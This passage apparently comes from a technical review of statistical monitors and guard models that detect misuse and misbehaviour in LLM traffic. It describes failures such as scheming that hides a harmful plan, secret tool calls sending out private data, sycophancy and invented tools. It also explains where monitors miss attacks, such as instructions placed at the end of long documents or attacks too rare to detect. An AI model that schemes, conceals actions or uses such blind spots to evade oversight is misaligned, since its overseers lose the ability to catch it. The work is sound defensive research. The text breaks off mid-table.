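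Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out how it works. The bank holds 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. For a new prompt, kNNGuard finds the 13 nearest and lets them vote, with closer examples counting for more:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour i, and $y_i$ is 1 for a rejected prompt and 0 for an allowed one. With only three neighbours, an allowed one at distance 0.1 and rejected ones at 0.2 and 0.4, the score would be 7.5/17.5, or 0.43. kNNGuard calculates one score from a sentence encoder and another from a language model's activations at nine layers, giving more weight to layers that separate the two classes well. It uses the score that is clearly further from 0.5, or blends the two if neither is.

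This makes kNNGuard a small classifier, not an OOD detector. If the distances to all the neighbours double, every weight halves and the score stays the same. A prompt unlike anything in the bank can therefore get the same score as one that closely matches the prompts stored there. kNNGuard flags a new style of attack only if the nearest examples in the bank are rejected prompts.

Ronchetti's audit also found that the activation score works less well on long prompts, a problem that affects other detectors based on activations. On a content safety benchmark, its AUC was 0.78 with one model and 0.71 with another for prompts of up to 256 tokens (word fragments), but 0.59 and 0.52 for prompts above 1,000 tokens. One reason is that activations change with length, so long prompts lie far from a bank of short ones whatever they contain. Using a separate bank for longer prompts raised the average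 AUC on the longest ones from 0.55 to 0.72. Adding scores for the activations at every 256th token, and averaging the two highest, raised it to 0.83. An operator who measures distance from a reference sample should compare prompts of similar length, or the monitor may mostly detect long documents.

The sentence encoder cut off every prompt after 256 tokens but still had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.76 on the longest prompts. Ronchetti found that harmful subject matter ran through the whole of these prompts, so the beginning was enough to score them. The encoder would miss one malicious instruction that an attacker put at the end of a long, harmless document.

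### Testing on failures the guard has never seen

An operator would normally add an OOD detector to an existing guard model, so the useful measure is how many new attacks the combination catches that the guard alone misses. Published guard models are hard to test this way because their developers trained them on huge collections of safety data, so researchers can't easily tell which attacks are new to them. A benchmark of new attacks also soon ends up in the training data for the next version.

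Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided the problem by training guard models themselves. Their benchmark, MOOD, provides 85,164 labelled training conversations that leave out seven kinds of failure, and tests the guards on those seven. They used a language model to check samples of the training data for each excluded failure. It flagged under 3% of conversations for six of the failures and 7.8% for the seventh, "controlling", and they attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

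MOOD's monitors read whole conversations, including the response. The threshold flags 1% of safe conversations from the same distribution as the training data. To combine the two kinds of monitor, Feng and colleagues add a multiple of the OOD score to the guard's score:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the choice doesn't depend on the seven new failures.

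One OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard's final-layer activations and those of safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Failure | What happens | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
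|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The model answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | The model invents a software tool or hides that one failed | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | The model secretly uses a tool, for example to send out private data | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | The model writes a program with a security hole | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
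| Scheming | The model's reasoning reveals a harmful plan and attempts to conceal it | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | The model flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | The model subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rises from 38.8% for the guard alone to 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance and 45.7% with perplexity added. These averages include familiar unsafe conversations, of which each of the three monitors catches about 91%. Over the seven new failures alone, the averages are lower, at 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%, but the gains are about the same size.

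Mahalanobis distance helped most with jailbreaks, the most relevant failure here, raising recall by 9 to 22 percentage points on all six models tested. For scheming, sycophancy and controlling, the users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training data and only the responses are unusual, so a monitor that embeds prompts alone could not detect these failures.

There are two reasons to be careful with the overall gain. Without an OOD detector, raising the guard's false positive rate from 1% to 2% increased average recall to 44.1%, almost as much as adding Mahalanobis distance did. The gain also depended on using activations from the trained guard. When Feng and colleagues used activations from the original Gemma model instead, average recall was only 39% to 40%, and jailbreak recall was 50% to 53%. A general sentence encoder has not learned to separate safe from unsafe text either,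 so its gain may also be smaller.

Still, the detector takes little compute compared with a larger guard. A Qwen2.5 guard with 1.5 billion parameters, combined with both OOD scores, reached an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard alone.

### Why insecure code stays near zero

In one of MOOD's examples, a user asks for help with an app that records car repairs. The model writes a function that deletes a record, but the function pastes the record's number directly into a database command, so an attacker could insert commands of their own. The request is ordinary, the program works, and a safe version would differ by only a few characters.

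Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a Qwen guard in two dimensions to see why the detectors struggle. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Insecure code lay off that line, but the Mahalanobis score raised recall only from 0% to 3.2%. Training a model to separate safe from unsafe conversations can erase differences that don't matter for that task. The guard had seen almost no insecure code in training, so its activations may hardly distinguish a secure program from an insecure one.

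Perplexity has a different weakness. It averages over all the tokens, so a few surprising ones have little effect. This is the dilution problem again, but within a single conversation. Feng and colleagues found it in the conversations about missing tools, and it probably applies to insecure code as well.

Training a Gemma 2 9B guard on the other six failures as well did not solve the problem, since it still caught only 1.9% of insecure code. But the same approach raised recall on scheming from 37.1% to 81.6%, a far larger gain than either OOD detector gave, so labelled examples of other failures can sometimes be more useful than a measure of novelty.

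### How much depends on the benign test prompts

Trust the Typical reports AUCs of up to 0.99, which measure how well a detector ranks prompts on its own. MOOD reports a gain of about seven percentage points in recall at a strict threshold. These results are not directly comparable, but the choice of benign test prompts probably explains part of the difference.

In most of Ganguly and colleagues' tests, the safe test prompts came from the same collections as the reference sample, and the harmful ones came from somewhere else. A detector can then score well by recognizing which collection a prompt came from, which Fomin's classifiers showed is easy. For violations of policies on computer code, Trust the Typical had an AUC above 0.99, but the safe prompts were general instructions, so a detector that flagged every question about code policy would also have scored well. Ganguly and colleagues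 also tested harmful prompts in more than 14 languages without matching each set to safe prompts in the same language.

Trust the Typical had an AUC of 0.93 on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse. For this test, Ganguly and colleagues built the reference sample from 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. The result shows that the method can learn what borderline prompts look like on a service that receives many of them, but not that a detector fitted to ordinary instructions would avoid flagging them.

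Trust the Typical did much worse on hh-rlhf, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. No method did much better than chance on it. Ganguly and colleagues note that the two responses may differ by a single word and that the preferred ones also contain toxic text, so the safe and harmful text overlapped. They contrast this result with HILL, a jailbreak that turns harmful requests into questions from a curious student, where Trust the Typical caught 44 of 46 prompts. But the safe prompts came from Dolly, which is not a collection of student questions, so the detector may have responded to HILL's style. On a tutoring service, honest students might trigger it too.

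MOOD's 1% false positive rate has the same weakness, because the safe test conversations resemble the training data. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them.

Evidence also suggests that some jailbreak prompts are not unusual. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the activations of several open models as they processed jailbreaks. At the end of the prompt, the activations often overlapped with those for benign prompts. They moved towards the harmful region only as the model wrote its reply. This shift took more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B and almost none in Vicuna 7B. A detector that monitored the reply stopped 95% of attacks on average, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. It used 10,000 malicious instructions as examples and a language model to confirm each alarm, so it isn't a pure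 OOD detector. But the results suggest that operators who can inspect replies should do so, because measuring distance on the prompt may be too early to reveal the attack.

An operator could test how much any of these scores depends on benign prompts being familiar. The operator would build the reference sample from one month's traffic, leaving out some groups of customers entirely, and set the threshold to flag 1% of the remaining benign prompts. They would then measure the share of prompts flagged from the omitted groups and from the following month. If that share is 10%, the detector is mostly detecting new customers.

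## Raising an alarm on a continuous stream

A monitor on a live service repeats its test on every new window, or after every prompt, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of benign windows and the windows are independent. The first false alarm comes after 1/0.05 = 20 windows on average. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64% in the first 20 windows and 99.4% in the first 100. The invented service fills 20 windows of 1,500 prompts in about four minutes, so it would get about 330 false alarms a day.

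The calculation is harder if the monitor moves its window forward one prompt at a time. Two consecutive windows of 1,500 prompts then share 1,499 of them, so their distances are almost equal and false alarms come in clusters. Dividing 1 by the false positive rate no longer gives the time to the first false alarm. Researchers who study this problem, called online change-point detection, therefore measure how long a monitor runs before it raises an alarm.

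### Run length and delay

Let T be the number of prompts a monitor has processed when it raises its first alarm. The average run length is the expected value of T when the traffic never changes. The detection delay is the expected value of T − k when a change begins after prompt k, counting only the runs with no earlier false alarm. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) uses these definitions. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) uses a stricter measure of delay, the worst case over all starting times for the change and all earlier traffic.

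The invented service receives 10 million prompts a day, so a monitor with an average run length of a million prompts would raise about ten false alarms a day if it restarted after each one. To get only one a week, the operator needs an average run length of 70 million. A false alarm can also come much sooner than the average. If false alarms arrive at random at a steady rate, a monitor with an average run length of a million has about a 10% chance of raising one in the first 100,000 prompts, which the service receives in less than a quarter of an hour.

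Giving each account its own monitor doesn't reduce the total number of false alarms. If 500,000 accounts send 20 prompts a day each, a monitor with an average run length of a million prompts would wrongly flag any given account about once in 137 years, but there would still be ten false alarms a day across all the accounts.

A higher threshold increases both the run length and the delay. For many methods, the run length grows roughly exponentially or faster as the threshold rises, while the delay grows much more slowly. An operator can therefore often make false alarms far rarer with a modest increase in delay.

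### Comparing the stream with a benign reference

*Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2015) turns the MMD test on windows into a running monitor. Here the test block is the latest W prompts, and each new prompt replaces the oldest. Like the detector of Liu and colleagues, the scan B-statistic averages the squared MMDs between the test block and N benign reference blocks of the same size. It then divides this average by its standard deviation on benign traffic. The alarm threshold accounts for the repeated testing.

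Li and colleagues derived a formula that links the threshold to the average run length, so the operator doesn't have to run long simulations. In Wang's version, with blocks of 20 samples, an average run length of 5,000 requires a threshold of about 3.4 standard deviations, and a million requires about 4.7. The basic formula treats the statistic as roughly normal, but squared MMD has a longer upper tail, so Li and colleagues also provide a correction.

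The block size is a compromise. In Wang's simulations, with an average run length of 5,000, larger blocks lengthened the delay because the test block needed more changed samples to differ from the reference, while using more reference blocks shortened it. But every sample after the change there came from the new distribution. If attacks make up 5% of traffic, a block of 20 prompts contains one attack on average, and the dilution rule from the window tests implies that the operator needs blocks of a thousand or more.

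Large blocks require a lot of computation. For N reference blocks of W prompts, Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun put the work per new prompt at N × W², which is 45 million kernel evaluations for 20 blocks of 1,500 prompts. Keriven, Garreau and Poli (2018), in *NEWMA*, give a figure proportional to N × W, or 30,000 evaluations. The lower figure is probably for a program that stores old kernel values and calculates only those that involve new prompts.

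A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, doesn't need a fixed window. For each observation, the classical version divides its probability after the change by its probability before the change, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. If the total would become negative, it resets to zero. Flynn and Yoo explain that this gives the best possible tradeoff between run length and worst-case delay, but only if the operator knows the distributions before and after the change exactly. The classical version therefore can't be used for an unknown attack.

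Flynn and Yoo's kernel CUSUM replaces the logarithm with a very small MMD estimate. It takes two new prompts, x and x′, and two random reference prompts, y and y′, and updates the total Z:

$$v=k(x,x')+k(y,y')-k(x,y')-k(x',y)-\delta$$

$$Z_{\text{new}}=\max(0,\;Z_{\text{old}}+v)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when Z exceeds a threshold h. On benign traffic, v averages −δ, so Z usually stays near zero. After a change, v averages MMD² − δ, so Z climbs steadily only if MMD² is larger than δ.

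The allowance δ therefore limits how rare an attack can be and still be detected. Flynn and Yoo used δ = 1/128 in three of their four experiments. If the squared MMD between pure attack traffic and benign traffic is 0.2, close to the 0.216 in the eight-point example, then with δ = 1/128 attacks must make up about 20% of the traffic before Z climbs. A smaller δ would let the monitor detect rarer attacks, but the operator would have to raise h to keep the same guaranteed run length.

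Kernel CUSUM takes very little computation, with four kernel evaluations for every two prompts. It stores only the reference pool, the total and the previous prompt. But each estimate uses just two new prompts, so it varies a lot by chance.

Flynn and Yoo prove that the average run length grows at least exponentially with h, while the worst-case delay grows at most linearly. In their example of a hypothetical change with a squared MMD of 1/6, raising the guaranteed run length from 10,000 observations to a million raises the upper bound on the delay from about 16,300 observations to 25,100. These bounds are loose, since a delay of 16,300 is longer than the run length of 10,000. In simulations on four-dimensional data, the delay also grew slowly as the run length increased. The hardest change to detect was from a normal to a uniform distribution with the same mean and variance.

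Jiang and Bodenham describe a later kernel CUSUM by Wei and Xie that compares recent windows of several lengths with reference blocks and uses the largest standardized distance. The choice of window length therefore matters less, but the operator still has to set a maximum.

### Comparing the stream with its own past

NEWMA needs no benign reference. Keriven and colleagues start from the exponentially weighted moving average, an average that gives recent observations more weight. The monitor keeps two of these averages for the same stream of feature vectors z(x), such as random Fourier features, and updates one faster than the other:

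$$u_t=(1-a)\,u_{t-1}+a\,z(x_t)$$

$$v_t=(1-b)\,v_{t-1}+b\,z(x_t)$$

Here a is larger than b, so u follows recent traffic more closely than v does. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance between u and v exceeds a threshold. It never has to store a prompt, which helps if privacy rules limit what the operator can keep.

Keriven and colleagues show that this is equivalent to comparing a weighted average of the latest B prompts with one of everything earlier, where B is the following number, rounded up:

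$$B=\frac{\ln(a/b)}{\ln\big((1-b)/(1-a)\big)}$$

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, B is 255. The operator still sets the window, but now through the two rates. With 1,000 random frequencies, the two averages contain 4,000 numbers, which take about 16 kilobytes at four bytes each. Giving each of the invented service's 500,000 accounts its own monitor would take about 8 gigabytes, which is feasible on one server.

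Online RFF-MMD, the 2025 method of Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun, tests many window sizes at once, so there is no need to choose one. For sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it compares that many of the latest prompts with all earlier ones. To do this efficiently, it stores the stream as blocks, each holding the sum of its prompts' feature vectors and the number of prompts.

1. Convert the new prompt into its vector z(x) and add it to the list as a block with a count of 1.
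2. At each boundary between blocks, average the vectors on either side and calculate the distance between the two averages. This approximates the MMD between recent and earlier traffic.
3. Multiply the distance by $\sqrt{c_1c_2/(c_1+c_2)}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the numbers of prompts on the two sides. This puts short and long windows on a comparable scale.
4. If any result reaches the threshold, raise an alarm and discard the blocks from before the change.
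5. While the two newest blocks have equal counts, merge them by adding their sums and their counts.

After six prompts, for example, one block covers the first four and another covers the last two. Merging keeps the list to at most 24 blocks over the first 10 million prompts. The block boundaries only roughly match the ideal windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 prompts.

To guarantee an average run length of at least γ, the operator can set the threshold to:

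$$c=\sqrt2+\sqrt{2\ln\big(4\gamma\log_2(2\gamma)\big)}$$

This holds for any number of random frequencies and any distribution of benign prompts, as long as the prompts are independent. The threshold is about 7.5 for a run length of a million and 8.2 for 70 million.

When the earlier traffic contains many more prompts than the recent window, the scaled distance for a window of m prompts is roughly √m times the MMD, so detection takes about c²/MMD² prompts. The table gives rough delays for different attack fractions, assuming a squared MMD of 0.2 for pure attack traffic and a run length of a million.

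| Attack fraction | Prompts before an alarm | Attack prompts among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 280 | 280 |
| 5% | 110,000 | 5,600 |
| 0.01% | 28 billion | 2.8 million |

The last row uses the invented service's attack fraction, and the service would take more than seven years to receive 28 billion prompts. This estimate is higher than the earlier one of 375 million prompts for pooled traffic, partly because the threshold must hold for every benign distribution and for a million repeated tests.

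Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun also prove an upper bound on the delay when the threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α. If k prompts arrive before the change, then with probability at least 1 − α the delay is at most a constant times $\ln(2k/\alpha)/\mathrm{MMD}^2$. The proof requires enough traffic before the change and enough random frequencies. The required number of frequencies grows with 1/MMD⁴, so halving the attack fraction multiplies it by 16. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, so for some kinds of attack, any monitor will have a longer delay when attack prompts make up a smaller share of the traffic.

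In their experiments, Online RFF-MMD had a shorter average delay than the scan B-statistic, NEWMA and Wei and Xie's kernel CUSUM on every change. Some changes replaced 20-dimensional normal data with data from a normal mixture, a Laplace or a uniform distribution. Others switched a stream of handwritten zeros to a different digit. Online RFF-MMD started with only 64 observations from before the change, while the two methods that need a reference received 1,000 more.

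For these comparisons, Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun set each threshold by simulation. When they used the formula above instead, the delays were longer, but the method still reliably detected every digit change except the switch to 5 at a guaranteed run length of 100,000. Setting a threshold by simulation is difficult at the scale of a large service. In their simulations, they processed ten times the target run length and repeated this 100 times. For a target of a million prompts, the same procedure would take a billion prompts, or 100 days of the invented service's traffic, unless the operator reuses prompts.

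None of these streams contained text, and the changes were complete, equivalent to an attack fraction of 100%. The other three methods used windows of at most 50 observations, which may not have been the best choice for them.

Choosing a window involves a trade-off, because keeping more past data reduces chance variation but slows the response. Jiang and Bodenham's method adjusts the window as data arrive, discarding old data sooner when a new observation differs from the recent average. It needs a constant amount of computation per observation, and they report better results than several other kernel methods on simulated and real data. However, the method monitors only the squared length of the average feature vector. If the traffic moves to a new region but keeps its shape, that length is the same before and after the move, so the monitor could detect the change only while its average still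 mixes old and new prompts.

| Method | What it stores | Benign reference | Window | Work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan B-statistic | Reference pool and the latest W prompts | Required | Fixed | N × W², or about N × W with updating |
| Kernel CUSUM (Flynn and Yoo) | Reference pool, one total and the previous prompt | Required | None, but needs an allowance δ | Two kernel evaluations on average |
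| NEWMA | Two average vectors | Not required | Set by the two rates | Grows with r, the number of frequencies |
| Online RFF-MMD | One sum and count per block | Not required | None to choose | Grows with r × log n after n prompts |

### A change is not the same as a distance from benign traffic

NEWMA and Online RFF-MMD compare the stream with its own past, so they detect changes in traffic rather than measure how far the traffic lies from a benign sample. If an attack is already under way when the monitor starts, it is part of the baseline and raises no alarm. When that attack stops, the monitor may raise an alarm because the traffic has changed back to normal.

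A new attack also becomes part of the baseline if it continues. After n prompts from a new distribution, the expected distance between NEWMA's two averages is $(1-b)^n-(1-a)^n$ times the full gap. With the rates above, this is 70% of the gap after 255 prompts and 5% after 3,000. If the distance hasn't crossed the threshold by then, it probably never will. The invented service receives 3,000 prompts every 26 seconds, so an operator monitoring all of its traffic would have to choose much slower rates.

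A fixed reference solves this problem. The monitor compares a single moving average with a stored average of benign prompt embeddings, and the two stay far apart for as long as the attack lasts. But they also stay apart after benign drift, so a monitor with an old reference can keep raising alarms about a harmless change that a monitor without a fixed reference would soon adapt to.

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun describe a version of Online RFF-MMD for cases where the benign distribution is known. It compares windows of doubling length with the benign mean embedding, so later attacks cannot enter the baseline. An operator could approximate that embedding by storing the average vector of a very large reference sample. This version seems best suited to detecting misuse because it measures distance from benign traffic without a fixed window. The operator could run the ordinary version alongside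 it to tell a new shift from an old one.

### Betting on the direction of the shift

All these methods fix the kernel in advance, which spreads their sensitivity over many possible changes. A monitor focused on where the attack prompts would appear could ignore chance variation elsewhere. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns where to focus from the stream. It treats monitoring as a game in which a program, the bettor, tries to win money by predicting how the traffic has shifted.

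1. Using only earlier prompts, the bettor chooses a function $f_t$ that should give high scores to prompts from after the shift. This function plays the role of the witness function in MMD.
2. The next prompt $x_t$ arrives. Its return is its score minus the average score of m benign calibration prompts $y_1,\dots,y_m$:

$$r_t=f_t(x_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f_t(y_i)$$

3. The monitor updates the bettor's wealth M, which starts at zero. The number λ sets the size of the bet:

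$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t)$$

4. The monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches 1/α.

The 1 added to the wealth at each step is a new stake, needed because the shift could begin at any time. If every return were zero, M would equal the number of prompts so far and reach 1/α after 1/α prompts. On benign traffic, the bettor cannot expect to win, so its expected wealth never exceeds the total of the stakes. The average run length is therefore at least 1/α, whichever functions the bettor chooses.

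If the bettor has found the shift, its wealth grows much faster. Suppose every return is 0.3 and λ is 0.5. The wealth then grows by 15% per prompt, plus the new stakes, and reaches 10,000 after 52 prompts and a million after 85. Real returns vary and are smaller when attacks are rare, so a fixed bet of this size could then lose more through chance variation than it gains from the attack. Zhou and colleagues used λ = 0.5 throughout and left adaptive bets to other work.

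The simplest bettor finds the point in the past stream where the average embedding seems to have changed most, then trains a logistic regression on the embeddings to separate the prompts before that point from those after it. The regression's output is the next scoring function. Another version replaces the embeddings with answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model proposes about the texts.

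The exact guarantee requires the true average score on benign traffic, which the operator doesn't know. Using calibration prompts instead makes the guarantee asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit as m grows. It also requires the following:

- The observations in the stream are independent and, before the change, come from one fixed distribution.
- The calibration prompts come from the same distribution and are independent of the stream.
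- The bettor chooses each function from past stream data only and never uses the calibration prompts.
- The scores have a fixed range, the bets are small enough for that range, and the scoring functions are not too complex.

Zhou and colleagues also assume a technical condition on how the alarm times vary. In simulations with calibration sets of 10 to 1,000 examples, the average run length was above its target in every case except a set of 10 with a target of 10,000. They therefore used 30 calibration examples in their experiments.

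A calibration set of thirty prompts may be far too small for a large service. The calibration error stays the same throughout a run, so if the benign average is slightly too low, the bettor has a small advantage on every prompt. Averaging over many calibration sets can hide this, because very long runs from some sets offset short runs from others. An operator has only one calibration set at a time but can fill it from millions of past prompts, and so has little reason to keep it small.

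### Learned directions against fixed ones

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on restaurant reviews. Each stream had 50 ordinary reviews, followed by up to 300 in which the share mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The fixed monitors scored each review by its distance from the centre of the benign embeddings, or by its similarity to a direction chosen in advance. Zhou and colleagues set all the monitors to the same target run lengths.

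The learned monitors detected the shift sooner than the fixed ones. The fastest used questions proposed by GPT-4.1 mini, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere, and was only slightly slower than an ideal monitor that knew the true difference between the average embeddings. A fixed monitor whose direction came from a written description of the true shift was slow, so an operator who correctly guesses and describes the next attack style may still choose a poor direction in embedding space.

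The second test used clinical notes from the University of California, San Francisco. An AI scribe drafted the notes, clinicians edited them, and each observation consisted of the differences between the draft and the final note. The shift came from a real model update in February 2026. All the learned monitors detected it substantially faster than the fixed ones. This time the embedding bettor and an ensemble beat the language model's questions alone, probably because the update changed the overall structure of the drafts. In a third test, on bird photographs, the ensemble and the questions were fastest.

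These results are promising for detecting attacks nobody has described in advance, but the shifts were large. The rise in mentions of ambience was equivalent to replacing 75% of the ordinary reviews with ones that all mention it. The streams were also short, and the target run lengths were far below a million. Learned directions beat distance to a centroid, but none of the fixed monitors used MMD, so the study doesn't show whether they also beat the kernel methods above.

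The version with questions is also expensive because, unlike the embedding bettor, it needs language model calls. These calls cost $2.26 for the median restaurant stream, which had at most 350 reviews, or at least 0.6 cents per review. At that price, the invented service would spend about $65,000 a day.

### When prompts depend on one another

Most of the guarantees above assume that benign prompts are independent draws from one distribution. Sessions, repeated templates and daily cycles break this assumption. Xie adds that people adapt their prompts to the model's previous answers, so the order of the prompts carries information.

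Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, show how dependence increases the error in MMD. Let Σ be an upper limit on the total kernel correlation between one observation and all later ones. A sample of n observations then contributes at most this much to the error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2\Sigma}{n}}$$

For independent data, Σ is zero. In the earlier example of 50 customers who each send 30 nearly identical prompts, suppose each customer's prompts arrive together and have almost no similarity to anyone else's. On average, 14.5 similar prompts then follow each one, so Σ = 14.5 and the numerator is 30. The error limit for the 1,500 prompts is therefore the same as for 50 independent ones.

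Chen and colleagues propose a CUSUM that allows for this. At each step it calculates the MMD between a buffer of recent observations and a past benign sample, subtracts the error limit and a small margin, and adds the result to a running total. It compares pairs of consecutive observations, so it can also detect a change in which observations tend to follow each other, even if the overall mix stays the same. An escalating jailbreak might produce such a change, but the method has not been tried on prompts.

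The allowance for dependence makes the monitor less sensitive. For a window of those 1,500 prompts, the error limit is 0.14. If pure attack traffic has a squared MMD of 0.2, an attack would have to make up about 32% of the window to exceed that limit, compared with 6% if the prompts were independent. Chen and colleagues say that the operator cannot calculate the limit exactly and should use a high estimate, which raises these fractions.

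The proof covers Markov chains, in which the next observation depends only on the current one, and assumes that the chain's rules stay fixed until the change and that the influence of its starting point fades quickly. Prompts from a single conversation may depend on much more than the previous prompt, and a daily cycle changes the rules every hour. The only test used a simulated linear system, so the work is better evidence of how dependence between observations affects detection than of how a monitor would perform on real traffic.

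Another option is to reduce the dependence before monitoring, for example by keeping one random prompt from each session. This prevents one long session from dominating a window, but it discards most of the data. It also gives less weight to an attacker who sends many prompts in one session, and it doesn't correct for time-of-day effects.

Daily cycles are a particular problem for Online RFF-MMD because its baseline includes everything since the last alarm. If daytime prompts differ from that baseline by a squared MMD of only 0.0001, the test statistic crosses the threshold for a run length of a million after about 560,000 prompts, which takes 80 minutes on the invented service. The alarm would be statistically correct, since the distribution has changed, but it would have nothing to do with misuse.

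In betting, the exact game allows dependent prompts, as long as the bettor cannot expect to win given everything that has happened so far. A fixed calibration set doesn't ensure this, because it measures the average score over all benign traffic rather than the expected score in the middle of a session. If a user has just asked ten questions about one contract, the bettor can predict that the next will be similar and win when it is. A more adaptive bettor could therefore raise more false alarms on dependent traffic. The scribe experiment didn't test this, because Zhou and colleagues drew the notes at random from the periods before and after the update, which removed any dependence between neighbouring notes.

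Xie proposes monitoring changes in the conditional distribution, the distribution of a score given the past. For prompt embeddings, an operator might predict each prompt's distance from the reference sample using the hour, the type of customer and the earlier prompts in the session. The monitor would add up the differences between predicted and actual distances. A long session about one contract would produce small differences, while the same prompts from 50 unrelated accounts might produce larger ones. Xie doesn't test such a monitor, and its performance would be limited by how well it predicts ordinary behaviour.

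Xie also recommends anytime-valid methods, whose guarantees hold even if the operator checks the results continually and stops when they look interesting. Monitoring by betting is one such method. These methods solve the problem of repeated testing but still depend on a correct description of benign traffic. Xie notes that after a real change, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and recalibrate.

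Until someone tests these methods on real prompt streams, operators should treat a theoretical run length as a starting point. They can check it by replaying several months of past traffic in its original order, with sessions intact, and counting the alarms. A target of one false alarm a week implies about 13 in three months. If the replay produces 100 alarms, the operator can raise the threshold and test it on a later period not used to choose it.

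## False alarms when ordinary traffic changes

A monitor's false alarms come from sampling noise, the chance differences between batches of the same traffic, and from benign drift, harmless changes in the traffic itself. This is why a replay of past traffic will often produce more alarms than the theory predicts. Calibration controls only the sampling noise, since the size of next month's drift cannot be predicted from old traffic.

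### Why larger windows make drift worse

Suppose benign traffic moves away from the reference by an MMD of δ. An operator who wants no alarms about harmless changes of this size has to set the threshold above δ. Without drift, an attack with attack fraction ρ moves the traffic by ρG, where G is the MMD between pure attack traffic and benign traffic. The monitor can therefore detect the attack only if:

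$$\rho>\frac{\delta}{G}$$

This condition does not depend on the number of prompts. With unlimited prompts, the operator would know both distances exactly, but a smaller attack would still be closer to the reference than the harmless change is.

In the earlier example of a new school term, 2% of the invented service's traffic turned into homework questions. If those questions lie as far from ordinary traffic as the attack does, δ is 0.02G. An attack then has to exceed 2% of traffic, 200 times the service's actual attack fraction, before its distance stands out.

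A larger window reduces sampling noise but not the drift. If pure attack traffic again has a squared MMD of 0.2, the homework questions add 0.02² × 0.2, or 0.00008, to the squared distance. Sampling noise adds roughly 1/n in a window of n prompts, provided the reference sample is much larger than the window.

| Prompts in window | Squared distance from chance | Drift as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
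| 1,500 | 0.00067 | 0.12 |
| 15,000 | 0.000067 | 1.2 |
| 150,000 | 0.0000067 | 12 |
| 10 million | 0.0000001 | 800 |

The monitor would hardly react to the new term with windows of 1,500 prompts, but with one window for the whole day, it would raise an alarm every day until the operator changed the reference or the threshold. Detecting rare attacks requires large windows, so an operator who pools all the traffic must either miss these attacks or accept alarms about small harmless changes.

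Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) saw a similar effect in a simulation in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*. They adjusted the reference sample to match a harmless change in the data, but the adjustment was slightly wrong. False alarms became a bigger problem as the samples grew. The adjustment probably improved with more data, but MMD's ability to detect the remaining error seems to have improved faster.

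Small windows can also produce many false alarms if the drift is large. Judging by the recall that Liu and colleagues measured, if a new customer supplies 5% of the service's prompts, and they are as distinctive as the extraction prompts, the monitor will flag about 59% of windows, or 3,900 a day. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that benign traffic may drift and make a fixed reference or threshold out of date.

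The limit applies only to distance. Homework questions and attack prompts may lie in different directions from the reference, and the witness function could show this, but someone would still have to decide which direction is harmful.

### How far real prompts drift

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured drift in real chatbot traffic. Their framework, called LENS, uses the first prompt from each of 479,000 WildChat conversations that a classifier had marked as English. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024. The study compares prompts in 192 settings of three kinds:

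- **Time (64 settings).** Seegmiller and Preum sorted the prompts by date, split them into 12 equal parts, and compared each later part with a sample of earlier traffic.
- **User group (56 settings).** They grouped users by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, which gave eight groups with enough data.
- **Region (72 settings).** They compared nine cities or states, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

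Each comparison used 1,000 prompts from each side. To measure how much samples differ by chance, the study also compared 72 random pairs of samples from the whole collection.

LENS uses MAUVE, the Δ-score and BLEU, not MMD. MAUVE divides the embedding space into clusters and compares how the two samples are distributed among them. Its score is close to 1 for nearly identical samples and close to 0 for very different ones. The Δ-score estimates the chance that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the old prompts as a random old prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU measures how many words and phrases the samples share.

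| Comparison | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
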